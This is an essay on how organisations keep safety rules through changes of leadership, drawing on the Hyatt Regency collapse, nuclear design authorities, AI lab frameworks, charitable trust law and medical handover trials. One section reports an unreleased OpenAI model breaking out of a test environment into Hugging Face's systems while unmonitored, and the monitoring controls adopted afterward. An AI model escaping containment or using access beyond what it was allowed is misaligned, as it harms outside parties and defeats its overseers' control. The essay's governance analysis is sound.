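In the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel, the fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the approved design, long steel rods ran down from the roof, through the beams of the upper walkway, to the beams of the lower one. A nut on the rod held up each beam. The steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the upper walkway and one from the upper walkway to the lower. A long rod would have needed a screw thread along much of its length, which is awkward to make and easy to damage.

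The walkways looked almost the same, but the upper one now had to hold up the lower one. Imagine two people hanging from a rope, one above the other. If the lower person lets go of the rope and grabs the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands carry twice as much. If W is the weight that one walkway puts on each rod, the forces were as follows:

| Where | One long rod | Two short rods |
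|---|---|---|
| Rod at the roof | 2W | 2W |
| Nut under the upper walkway's beam | W | 2W |
| Nut under the lower walkway's beam | W | W |

An engineer who checked only the rods at the roof would have found no difference.

According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), the original connection was already too weak. On a scale where the building code required it to hold 100 units, it could hold only about 60. The new arrangement doubled the requirement to 200, but the connection could still hold only about 60. On July 17, 1981, about 63 people were on the two walkways, and the load on a connection reached 31 percent of the code requirement, or 62 units. Both walkways fell, and 113 people died. With the original long rods, the same crowd would have put only about 31 units on the connection, and the Bureau concluded that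 it would have held.

According to the timeline in *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, the change came out of discussions between the fabricator and the structural engineers in early 1979, and the two firms later disagreed about what they had said by telephone. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the fabricator's drawings to show that they had reviewed them, but nobody recalculated the force on the nut, perhaps because each firm assumed that another had. Missouri eventually revoked the licenses of two of the engineers.

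### The nuclear design authority

A nuclear plant may run for 60 years, and by then the companies that designed it may have merged or left the industry. INSAG's *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003), usually called INSAG-19, covers how to keep a design sound for that long and what designers, operators and regulators are each responsible for. INSAG, a group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency, concluded that the company operating the plant should have its own design authority.

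Operators lose track of a design not only when people retire but also when the plant changes, usually in small steps that each look harmless. Suppose an emergency generator has 10 percent more power than the plant needs in an accident. Over 20 years, ten engineers each add a piece of equipment that uses 1.5 percent of the original requirement. Each checks that the generator can handle the new equipment, but if they all start from the original figures, nobody notices that the total has reached 15 percent. Somebody has to keep the running total and know what the spare power was for.

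The design authority therefore has to know how the plant is designed and why, keep the records up to date, and approve every change. It can't be expert in everything, so it relies on "responsible designers" for items such as the reactor vessel or the fuel. These are usually the outside firms that made the items, and they formally agree to maintain the detailed knowledge. The design authority can ask them to do the calculations, but it needs enough expertise of its own to judge the answers.

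Suppose an engineer wants to replace an obsolete cooling pump with a different model. Procedures vary between countries, but the request would typically go through these steps:

1. The engineer describes the problem as well as the proposed solution, in case there is a better one.
2. The design authority looks up what the old pump had to do, including in an accident, and which safety calculations depend on it.
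3. It decides how much the change matters for safety. A serious change may need the regulator's permission.
4. The responsible designer calculates the effects, for instance whether the new pump draws more power from the emergency generator.
5. Someone who did not do this work checks it independently.
6. The design authority approves the change, rejects it or asks for more evidence. A plant manager who wants to restart the reactor cannot approve it instead.
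7. After installation, staff test the pump and update the drawings, instructions and training. The authority files the reasons for the change with the original design.

At the Hyatt Regency, step 4 would have exposed the problem in a few minutes, if anyone had done it.

The procedure can also fail. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant in 2010 and 2011 with new ones that differed from the originals in several ways. Edison followed the procedure and concluded that it did not need the regulator's advance approval for the main design changes. Mitsubishi, the manufacturer and responsible designer, had used a computer model that underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes, so it did not foresee that they would vibrate against each other. Edison did not catch the mistake. One tube leaked in January 2012, inspectors found unexpected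 wear in more than 3,000 others, and Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013.

### Who owns the rules at AI companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has included a Responsible Scaling Officer since its first version in 2023. Under the July 2026 version, the officer decides how to interpret the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, and oversees whether the work gets enough resources. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do about a model. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects a majority of its directors.

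The policy does not require the officer to be independent of the people who build the models, whereas the Navy does not let one person hold both kinds of job on a submarine. Jared Kaplan, who was the officer when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, is also the company's chief science officer. He understood the policy, but he was also partly responsible for the progress that a pause would have stopped.

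OpenAI gave its Safety Advisory Group a weaker role. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* announced the group in December 2023, and the second version set out the group's powers more fully in April 2025. The group reviews test results and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the decision and can do so without waiting for the group. The board can reverse the decision.

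Company leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms, and they expect to rotate the chair. OpenAI argues that this brings in fresh perspectives, and that leaders can reappoint people for continuity. But if they reappointed 70 percent of the members each year, only about a third of the original group would remain after three years. Members who want another term also have a reason not to annoy the leaders who decide whether to reappoint them.

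| | Nuclear design authority | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over a risky decision | Must approve every design change | Decides together with the chief executive | Recommends |
| Who approves changes to the rules | The authority, and the regulator for serious changes | The board, after consulting the Trust | Company leaders, after the group's recommendation |
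| Length of service | Permanent body | No term in the policy | One year, renewable |

The group still existed in May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under the framework, the group is one of seven officials and bodies that can propose changes, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. The lawyers can judge what the law requires but may not know why an engineer chose a particular threshold. For example, the framework still measures biological risk against the tools available in 2021, and still does not explain why.

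It is less clear who else at OpenAI understands the whole design. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks. Experts who work close to the models may well spot problems sooner, as The Next Web acknowledges. But someone still has to notice when a change that looks safe to the biologists causes trouble for the cybersecurity team, much like the extra equipment on the emergency generator.

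### The case against obeying founders

One objection to a design authority is that it may protect a bad design. The Hyatt Regency's builders would have saved lives by keeping the original rods, but even the original connection fell 40 percent short of the building code. A stronger objection is that founders have no right to control the people who come after them, even if the founders' plans were good.

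Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later Louis XVI's finance minister, argued against charitable endowments in a 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*. He argued that founders give money for a purpose forever, but they cannot foresee what people will need or pass on their enthusiasm to the officials who will run the charity in later centuries. If every person who ever lived had kept an undisturbed tomb, he wrote, the living would eventually have had to dig up the graves to find land for crops.

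The philosopher John Stuart Mill took a similar view in 1833. He objected to treating what a dead person happened to want on one day as a law for centuries, when that person might have changed their mind the next morning. He thought the state should respect a founder's instructions for a limited time and could redirect the money afterward. But in 1869 he defended endowments as a way to try out ideas that the government and the majority disliked.

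Thomas Jefferson thought every law and constitution should expire after about 19 years. "The earth belongs in usufruct to the living," he wrote to James Madison in September 1789, meaning that each generation may use the world but not restrict how its successors use it. He calculated the limit from French mortality tables, which implied that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years. After that, most living adults would never have had a chance to consent to the laws made before then.

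Jefferson's rule would be far too strict for an AI company. Suppose a company makes its promises when it has 100 employees, then doubles in size within a year while 10 of the original employees leave. Only 90 of its 200 employees would have been there when it made the promises, so the promises would expire within that year.

Madison replied in 1790 that the living also inherit benefits, such as roads or the results of a war of independence, and can fairly inherit the obligations that came with them. He warned that if every law had an expiry date, people could not rely on property or contracts as that date approached. He also thought that people in effect accepted a law if they could repeal it and did not.

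His first reply fits AI companies well. An employee who joined Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026 benefited from the reputation that earlier safety promises helped build, and could have chosen a different employer. More importantly, a safety promise mainly protects people outside the company. Turgot's charities spent money to satisfy the dead, whereas a company that keeps its promise to test for biological risk does so to protect people who might otherwise catch a disease.

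Turgot's point about ignorance is much harder to answer. The people who wrote AI safety frameworks in 2023 had never worked with systems like those of 2026. But their inexperience is mainly a reason to let successors change the rules. It does little to justify abandoning the purpose, because the founders did not need to foresee the technology to know that an epidemic would be bad.

### Making change hard but possible

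Founders can compromise by entrenching a rule, which means making it harder to change than an ordinary decision, but not impossible. If they make it too hard, their successors may throw out the whole system. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state to agree to an amendment. In 1782 Rhode Island blocked a tax on imports that Congress badly needed. Five years later, a convention that was supposed to propose amendments wrote a new constitution instead. It took effect once nine of the 13 states had approved it, in breach of the old rule. Amending the new constitution requires the agreement of three-quarters of the states.

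Entrenchment blocks some bad changes, but it also blocks some good ones. Suppose a board has seven directors who vote independently, and each has a 40 percent chance of supporting a bad change and an 80 percent chance of supporting a good one.

| Votes needed | Chance that a bad change passes | Chance that a good change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 29% | 97% |
| 5 of 7 | 10% | 85% |

Requiring one more vote blocks about two-thirds of the bad changes that would have passed and about an eighth of the good ones. That trade-off is worth making for a rule that prevents catastrophes, but not for a rule about expenses.

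The calculation is too optimistic, because directors of the same company don't vote independently. If a rival releases a better model, all seven feel the pressure in the same week, and an extra vote may be easy to get. The consent of an outside body is a stronger safeguard, if that body doesn't depend on the company's success.

Founders can also set a date for reviewing a rule. Jefferson suggested in 1816 that each generation should have a regular opportunity to revise its constitution. New York asks its voters every 20 years whether to hold a constitutional convention, and in 2017 they voted no. Unlike an expiry date, a review date leaves the rule in force unless somebody makes a case against it. OpenAI promised to review its framework at least once a year, which suits a fast-moving field better than every 20 years would.

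### Cy-près and the Buck Trust

Courts have centuries of experience with founders' outdated instructions. Under a doctrine called cy-près, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible", a court can redirect a charitable gift if its original purpose has become impossible or impracticable. The new purpose must be close to the old one, and traditionally the court must also find that the donor had a broader charitable aim.

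Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, while Jackson's relatives were fighting the will in court. In 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the gift and let the money go toward educating former slaves, which replaced a method that no longer made sense but still helped the people Jackson had wanted to help.

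The Buck Trust is a harder case because its purpose could still be carried out. Beryl Buck of Marin County, California, died in 1975 and left oil stock worth roughly $10 million to help the county's needy and support other charitable work there. Shell bought the oil company in 1979, and by the mid-1980s the trust was worth more than $300 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked a court in 1984 for permission to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby.

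This funding shock was unusual because the program suddenly had too much money for its original plan. The foundation argued that Buck could not have foreseen such a fortune and would have wanted it to do more good. Its opponents answered that Buck had named one county, and that the money could still do plenty of good there. In 1986 the judge rejected the foundation's request, ruling that a charity's managers could not use cy-près merely because they had found a more effective use for the money. A new foundation in Marin took over the trust, and part of the money went to institutions in the county whose work could benefit people elsewhere, including a research institute on aging.

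The ruling probably left some poor people in Oakland worse off. Many reformers think the doctrine is too strict, and American law has since loosened it slightly by letting courts change purposes that have become wasteful. But the strict rule prevented something worse, because donors could not rely on any instruction they gave if managers could redirect a gift whenever they thought of a better use for it. The San Francisco Foundation would not have profited from the change, but it would have gained freedom to pursue its own priorities, and it had to persuade a judge who had nothing to gain.

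An AI company that rewrites its framework usually decides for itself whether the old rule has failed and what should replace it.

### Telling revision from convenient weakening

These cases suggest several questions to ask about a proposed change:

- **Has an assumption behind the rule failed?** Anthropic's early policy called for a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a model. In 2024 the company extended this to six months because, according to Anthropic, the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. A prediction that an assumption will fail is weaker evidence. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally because less careful rivals might race ahead during a pause, but its policy admits that "this situation has not yet arisen".
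- **Does the new rule serve the purpose at least as well?** The longer interval between tests passes if the tests really did become more thorough. Outsiders could check by comparing the reports from before and after.
- **Does the decider gain?** Testing half as often is cheaper, so Anthropic gained. It does not follow that the change was wrong, but the company should have to provide better evidence for it.
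- **Why now?** Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its stricter security standard only days before the standard first applied. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing it. That may be right, but the argument does not seem to depend on anything the company had just learned, so it could have made it months earlier.
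- **Has someone who understands the rule, and gains nothing from changing it, checked the reasoning?** The Hyatt Regency's drawings had three stamps and no new calculation. The judge in the Buck case held a long trial.

It matters who gains from a change because people who benefit will often find a reason for it, true or not. Suppose that half of the assumptions behind a company's rules have failed, and that its officials always announce a real failure. Suppose also that a disinterested official wrongly announces a failure in 10 percent of the other cases, and an official who gains from the change does so in 60 percent. When the disinterested official announces a failure, the chance that it is real is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 91 percent. For the official who gains, it is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or 63 percent. An announcement from an official who gains can therefore deserve less trust even when that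 official is honest and right.

Sometimes no assumption has failed, but the founders made a mistake, as the Hyatt Regency's designers did with their original connection. Successors should be able to correct that too, as long as they can demonstrate the error.

Companies can also list the grounds for change in advance, as the invented lab did. OpenAI says that when it accepts a model's risks, it documents the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification. If it did the same for each rule in its framework, later disputes would be about whether a condition had been met, which is much easier to settle than what the founders would have wanted.

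### An assumption that failed in 2026

OpenAI's framework of December 2023 assumed that a model becomes dangerous mainly when the company releases it. The company could not release a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, but it could keep developing one unless the risk reached "critical". OpenAI kept this basic division in 2025, when it required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capabilities, and during development only for those at the "Critical" level. The assumption was reasonable in 2023, when a model in testing mostly answered questions and had few ways to affect anything outside the company.

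In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. On August 7, OpenAI determined that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities.

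OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new rules that followed. The company now monitors all tests and all trial-and-error training in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to other automated systems. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The company also isolated its experiments more strictly from the internet and said it would extend the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

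The change does well on most of the questions above. The assumption clearly failed, since a model that OpenAI had not released caused harm outside the company. The new rules serve the same purpose as the old ones and apply earlier in a model's life, though it will take time to learn how reliably the detectors work. The company also bears the burden of the new rules itself. It paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is a little too high. If the monitored work used half of OpenAI's computing power, the extra computing would be 10 percent of the total.

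OpenAI does benefit, because strict new rules look good to regulators and to investors ahead of an expected public share sale. But it could have gained much of that from a press release, without stopping any training.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 18, 2026, it was still only planning the update, though it suspected that Astra had already reached that level. It released Astra on September 3 with stronger protections, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that this was its first model at the Critical level. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI therefore changed its practices before its rules, which is better than the reverse, but successors cannot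 inherit a practice that nobody has written down.

It is also unclear who checked the reasoning. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow down in August. The company says it plans to involve outside organizations as its approach develops.

OpenAI was right to give up the assumption that unreleased models are fairly safe, but that does not justify every other change it may make in the new framework. A complete rewrite makes it easy to include unrelated changes. If OpenAI also relaxes its threshold for biological weapons, for example, the break-in at Hugging Face would not justify that change.

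## How should one leader hand a program over to the next?

A departing leader should work alongside a named successor until the successor can apply the program's rules to new cases, and should leave a list of promises that names the person responsible for each. Most of this advice comes from experience at nuclear plants, but the best measurements of handovers come from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at the end of every shift and a forgotten detail can injure someone the same night.

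### The I-PASS trial

I-PASS is a five-step checklist for handing over patients, with a training program built around it. The same steps could be adapted for the invented lab's biological test:

| Step | In a hospital | At the invented lab |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Which promises the lab is closest to breaking |
| Patient summary | What has happened so far | What each test is for and what it last found |
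| Action list | Check the blood test at midnight | Retest the updated model before March 1 |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If the fever rises, start antibiotics | If a business partner wants early access, finish the test first |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | The successor explains the plan and the reasons for it |

Amy Starmer of Boston Children's Hospital and colleagues introduced I-PASS in nine North American hospitals that train pediatricians. Junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and senior doctors watched real handovers and gave feedback. The researchers counted errors for six months before the training and for the same six months a year later. Nurses searched the records for possible errors, and two doctors judged each one without knowing which period it came from.

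*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports that errors fell by 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which suggests that the nurses had not simply become less thorough at finding problems.

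But the trial had no comparison group of hospitals without the training, so other improvements at the time may have contributed. The results also varied between hospitals. Errors fell clearly at six of the nine, and without the hospital that improved most, the overall fall would have been about 17 percent. Recorded mistakes in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero, which seems too large a drop for better handovers alone to explain. And because the hospitals introduced all the changes at once, nobody can tell how much the checklist helped.

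### Later trials

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes the program's extension to 32 hospitals, including some that treat adults, with outside coaches for 18 months. Junior doctors reported 47 percent less harm from bad handovers, but they knew about the program, which may have influenced their reports. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that teaches I-PASS, although statisticians with no connection to the company analyzed the data.

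Randomized trials have been less encouraging. In one, six pediatric intensive care units in Argentina adopted I-PASS, a checklist for handing over patients, one after another in 2018 and 2019. Doctors then followed the checklist much more closely, but the rate of preventable harm stayed at 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital. The trial was too small to rule out a fall of about a quarter in that rate.

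In *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018) randomly chose nine of 18 teams in a Vancouver hospital to learn a different checklist. These teams handed over about a third more patients, but made errors with 4.8 percent of them, compared with 4.1 percent for the other teams. With only 20 errors in total, that difference means little. In *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness*, by Parent, LaGrone and Albirair (2018), intensive care staff felt better prepared after similar training, but their patients did no better.

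Training usually improves what people tell each other at a handover, but it is less certain that this prevents harm, perhaps because nurses and other doctors in a careful unit already catch much of what a handover misses.

### Why a shift change is only a partial model

When junior doctors in a hospital finish a rotation, they hand over their patients for good. This is closer to a change of leader than a nightly handover, after which the doctor usually comes back the next day and can correct a misunderstanding. Denson, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients*, studied 230,701 hospital stays of American veterans. Patients whose junior doctor changed at the end of a rotation were more likely to die, even after adjustment for age, illness and length of stay.

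However, patients who stay longer are more likely to be in the hospital on the day of a changeover, and they tend to be sicker. When the researchers compared patients admitted just before a changeover with patients admitted two weeks later, they found no significant difference in deaths. In one intensive care unit, Denson, Knoeckel and Kjerengtroen (2019) tried a bedside handover with a checklist for these permanent changes. Staff carried it out well, but it did not reduce deaths or shorten stays.

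A change of leader is harder than a medical handover in two other ways. Both doctors want the patient to recover, but a new head of safety may arrive with instructions to launch faster. A bad medical handover also often has consequences within hours, while a lab might release several models before anyone needs the reason that the last leader forgot to mention.

### Finding the people whose departure would hurt most

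Nuclear operators have a method for deciding which handovers to prepare first. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, developed it because its workforce was aging. According to TVA (2006), about 35 percent of its nuclear staff had retired in six years. Since 1999, TVA has asked employees when they plan to retire, and about 80 percent answer.

Managers give each person two scores from 1 to 5, and multiply them:

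| Score | When the person will probably leave | How hard it would be to replace them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | Unique, unwritten knowledge; 3 to 5 years of training; nobody ready |
| 4 | In the third year | Some documents, or people elsewhere who know the work; 2 to 4 years |
| 3 | In the fourth year | Documents exist or colleagues know the work; 1 to 2 years |
| 2 | In the fifth year | Clear procedures; less than a year |
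| 1 | In the sixth year or later | Common skills that are easy to hire |

A total score of 20 or more requires an immediate plan with dates. The International Atomic Energy Agency spread the method through guides such as *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*. Eskom, South Africa's power company, uses similar factors in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024).

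Boyles (2006), in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations*, reports that managers at TVA's Sequoyah plant first identified ten high-priority people in a workforce of about 850. Six later dropped off the list. Two had retired after passing on what they knew, but the other four had only postponed their retirement, which lowered their scores whether or not anybody else had learned their jobs.

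Three posts on the invented lab's safety team show a more serious problem:

| Post | Leaving | Replacing | Score | Score if anyone might leave within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of biological testing, who designed the test, wrote little down and is leaving in spring | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Engineer whose contract ends this year, and whose work a colleague also knows | 5 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Adviser who alone remembers what the lab agreed with outside testers, and who plans to stay | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

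The adviser ranks last by the usual score. That might be sensible at a power plant, where people often stay until they retire. At an AI company, a rival could hire the adviser next week, and OpenAI's first two heads of preparedness each lasted less than a year. The lab would do better to assume that anyone might leave and rank people by how hard they are to replace. The IAEA partly corrects for this weakness in the score by recommending a plan for everyone who scores 5 for difficulty of replacement, even those who don't intend to leave.

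The IAEA calls its guidance expert opinion and admits that "implementation is often a weak point". It also warns that managers tend to give their best performers high scores, even when someone else could do the job.

### Naming a successor and working together

Naming a successor early gives that person time to learn while the leader can still answer questions. The Navy could choose Rickover's successors from officers he had trained for years. In 2004 Yan Zhang and Nandini Rajagopalan compared 204 changes of chief executive at American manufacturers and found that companies tended to perform better afterward if they had chosen the successor well in advance. But well-run companies may be more likely to plan ahead, and good profits do not show that a company kept its founders' purpose.

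The successor then needs time in the job alongside the predecessor. Boyles gives the example of a Sequoyah engineer who analyzed the plant's pipes with software that no other plant used. Managers estimated that a replacement could learn the software in about six months but would need at least two years to answer urgent questions quickly. The plan for replacing the engineer included courses, mentoring, practice tasks, and hiring someone to take over the replacement's old job. The plant began the plan in November 2003 and finished it in early 2006.

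This was the managers' own estimate, not a comparison of long and short overlaps. But it suggests that ending a handover once the successor can use the tools can be much too early. Few AI companies could spare two years. Google says Hassabis spent about one year handing over duties at DeepMind. A lab could instead require the successor to run at least one complete launch, from the first test to the final decision, while the predecessor watches. Carpenters at Ise similarly work on one rebuilding before they lead another.

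Overlap can also cause trouble if staff who dislike the successor's decisions keep appealing to the predecessor. The lab should announce the day authority passes, and after that the predecessor should only advise.

### Defending the rules and finding what nobody wrote down

Before taking over, the successor should defend the reason for each important rule against someone who wants to break it. The departing leader could play a product manager who needs to launch on Thursday and has a good argument for skipping a test. If the successor can only reply that the test is required, and can't explain why, the handover is not finished.

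The evidence for this is indirect. In I-PASS, the receiver repeats the main points, but the trials did not test that step separately. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who studied a short passage once and then tried three times to recall it remembered 61 percent of its ideas a week later. Students who studied it four times remembered 40 percent. Explaining a rule from memory should therefore help a successor remember it, though remembering the reason for a rule is easier than applying that reason well.

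An exit interview can uncover knowledge that the departing leader never thought to write down. TVA's questionnaire asks people what they had to learn the hard way, what they would tell a replacement if they had only one day left, and which sounds or readings seem alarming but are routine. Asked a question like the last one, a head of testing might explain that one group of test questions always gives odd results after a software update.

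The IAEA advises the manager, the departing employee and the successor to meet as often as possible. It also notes that some experts keep quiet because they fear losing their status or their job. Others are so used to a critical step that they don't recognize it as knowledge. Experts also can't describe what they never noticed, such as the impurity in Fogbank.

It is hard to tell from the nuclear industry's figures how well such interviews work. One sign of success the IAEA suggests is that staff carry out more than 80 percent of a program's plans, but a plant could achieve this while its new engineers still gave wrong answers. A better test would be to give the successor a real problem that the expert once solved.

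### A list of promises and a later review

A new leader can break a promise simply because nobody mentioned it. The IAEA's standard form for departing staff, which Boyles reproduces, covers unfinished work, continuing commitments, what the person had authority to approve, and who else can do each task. The supervisor then reassigns the duties.

An AI company could keep a similar register all the time instead of compiling it when someone resigns. The register would list each promise's exact wording, the people it was made to, its next deadline, an owner and a deputy. The owner should be someone with the authority to keep the promise. If the company has promised computing power to a safety team, for example, that would be the person who allocates the chips. American nuclear plants already track the commitments they make to their regulator, which suggests that such a list is practical but doesn't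 show how many broken promises it prevents.

Finally, the old and new leaders should meet again three to six months after the handover. By then the successor will know which questions the documents did not answer, and the predecessor may still remember the answers. They should also go through every rule that has changed since the handover and check that somebody decided to change it.

There is some evidence that a good routine can last that long. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, checked handovers at one, six, nine and 18 months after training. At 18 months, eight of the nine elements they measured were still better than before the training, although patients' outcomes had not clearly improved. The study had no comparison group without later checks, so it does not show whether the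 checks helped.

### When there is no time to overlap

If a leader dies, is dismissed or walks out, the leader's supervisor should fill in as much of the form for departing staff as possible, according to the instructions that Boyles reproduces. The supervisor will probably miss whatever only the leader knew, so safety staff should fill in the form every year, even if they have no plans to leave.

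A mass exit is worse because the deputies may leave too. Suppose 14 members of a 30-person team leave, about the same loss that Kokotajlo estimated at OpenAI. If they leave at random, these are the chances that nobody who remains will know a particular reason:

| People who knew the reason | Chance that all of them leave |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 9% |

The people who care most about a rule may resign together when the company breaks it, so at least one person who knows the reason for the rule should work outside the safety team. The company can also pay former staff to answer questions, and can release them from any confidentiality agreement that would prevent it. Those who left after a bitter dispute may still refuse.

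The company may also have to do less until it has enough trained people. In August 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration filled the gaps with supervisors, military controllers and people who had not joined the strike, but it also cut flights at busy airports while it trained replacements. An AI lab could decide in advance how many qualified testers a launch requires, and delay launches whenever it has fewer. American nuclear reactors already have a similar rule, which sets a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift.

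### A protected budget

A new leader can end a safety program without openly rejecting it by giving the team no money. To prevent this, before the new leader arrives, the board could approve the team's salaries and computing power for the leader's first 18 months and require a board vote for any cut.

The budget should state how much computing power the team gets each month, which OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team did not do. If a lab promises its safety team 10 percent of its computing power every month and delivers 4 percent, the team can complain to the board within weeks.

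A program's funding also depends on who can request it. The Federal Reserve funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, so that the bureau does not depend on Congress's annual budget. But the bureau's director has to request the money. In February 2025 a new acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter because it had enough in reserve. An arrangement meant to protect the budget from Congress had left it exposed to the bureau's own leader. At an AI company, the head of the safety team should be able to draw on the budget without the chief executive's approval.

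A protected budget could also keep a badly run team going, and a new leader may have good reasons to reorganize it. These are reasons to limit the protection to 18 months instead of making it permanent. By then the new leader should know the work well enough to explain to the board what to cut, and the team will have had time to show what the company would lose without it.

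## Can a company's legal structure bind its later leaders?

A company's legal structure can determine who chooses its later leaders, but it does much less to make those leaders serve the founders' purpose. OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 and did so, but had to take him back four days later. Anthropic has divided control among a trust, its founders and its employees, but no serious dispute has yet tested the arrangement.

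The protected budget for the invented lab's safety team would last only 18 months. Founders who want to bind their successors for decades usually write a purpose into the company's founding documents or give another body power over its leaders.

### What a stated purpose obliges leaders to do

The law makes a charity's purpose binding by treating the charity's money as dedicated to it. The directors can change the charity's methods and replace its staff, but they can't pay the money out as profits. To redirect it to a different purpose, they usually need a court's permission, which the Buck Trust's managers failed to get. In the United States, the state attorney general enforces these rules. Other directors can usually sue too, but the people the charity is meant to help generally can't, and donors often can't either.

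A public benefit corporation gives its directors more freedom. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. It doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors meet this duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't make a decision so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it.

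Suppose the invented lab is a public benefit corporation, and its testing team asks for another month before a launch. The board could wait and lose $200 million, or read the team's report carefully and launch on time. Both decisions would probably be legal. The status therefore protects leaders who want to put safety first from shareholders who would prefer the profit, but it does little to make other leaders put safety first. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own filing gives the company leeway.

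Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2 percent of the company or, if its shares trade on a stock exchange, $2 million worth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, equates 846.8 million Anthropic shares with about 5 percent of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. At the $83 a share that buyers paid in November 2026, 2 percent would be worth about $28 billion. Because Anthropic has gone public, shareholders need only $2 million worth, or about 24,100 shares. The standard is so lenient that the plaintiff would probably lose anyway. Somebody who caught a disease because of the company's product could not bring this kind of case.

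The company must also report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) promises a report every year and ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the company chooses the measures and assesses its own performance against them.

A Delaware company can give up its public benefit status. Until 2020 this took two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. Now it takes the board's approval and a simple majority of the shareholders' votes, unless the company's charter requires a larger majority.

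### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 its leaders set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, capped what investors could earn from it, and left the charity's board in control. They warned investors that the mission came before profit. On paper, these terms strongly protected the mission.

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, and gave almost no details. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote. It offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go. Many of them also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. The board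 gave in. An independent review later found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down.

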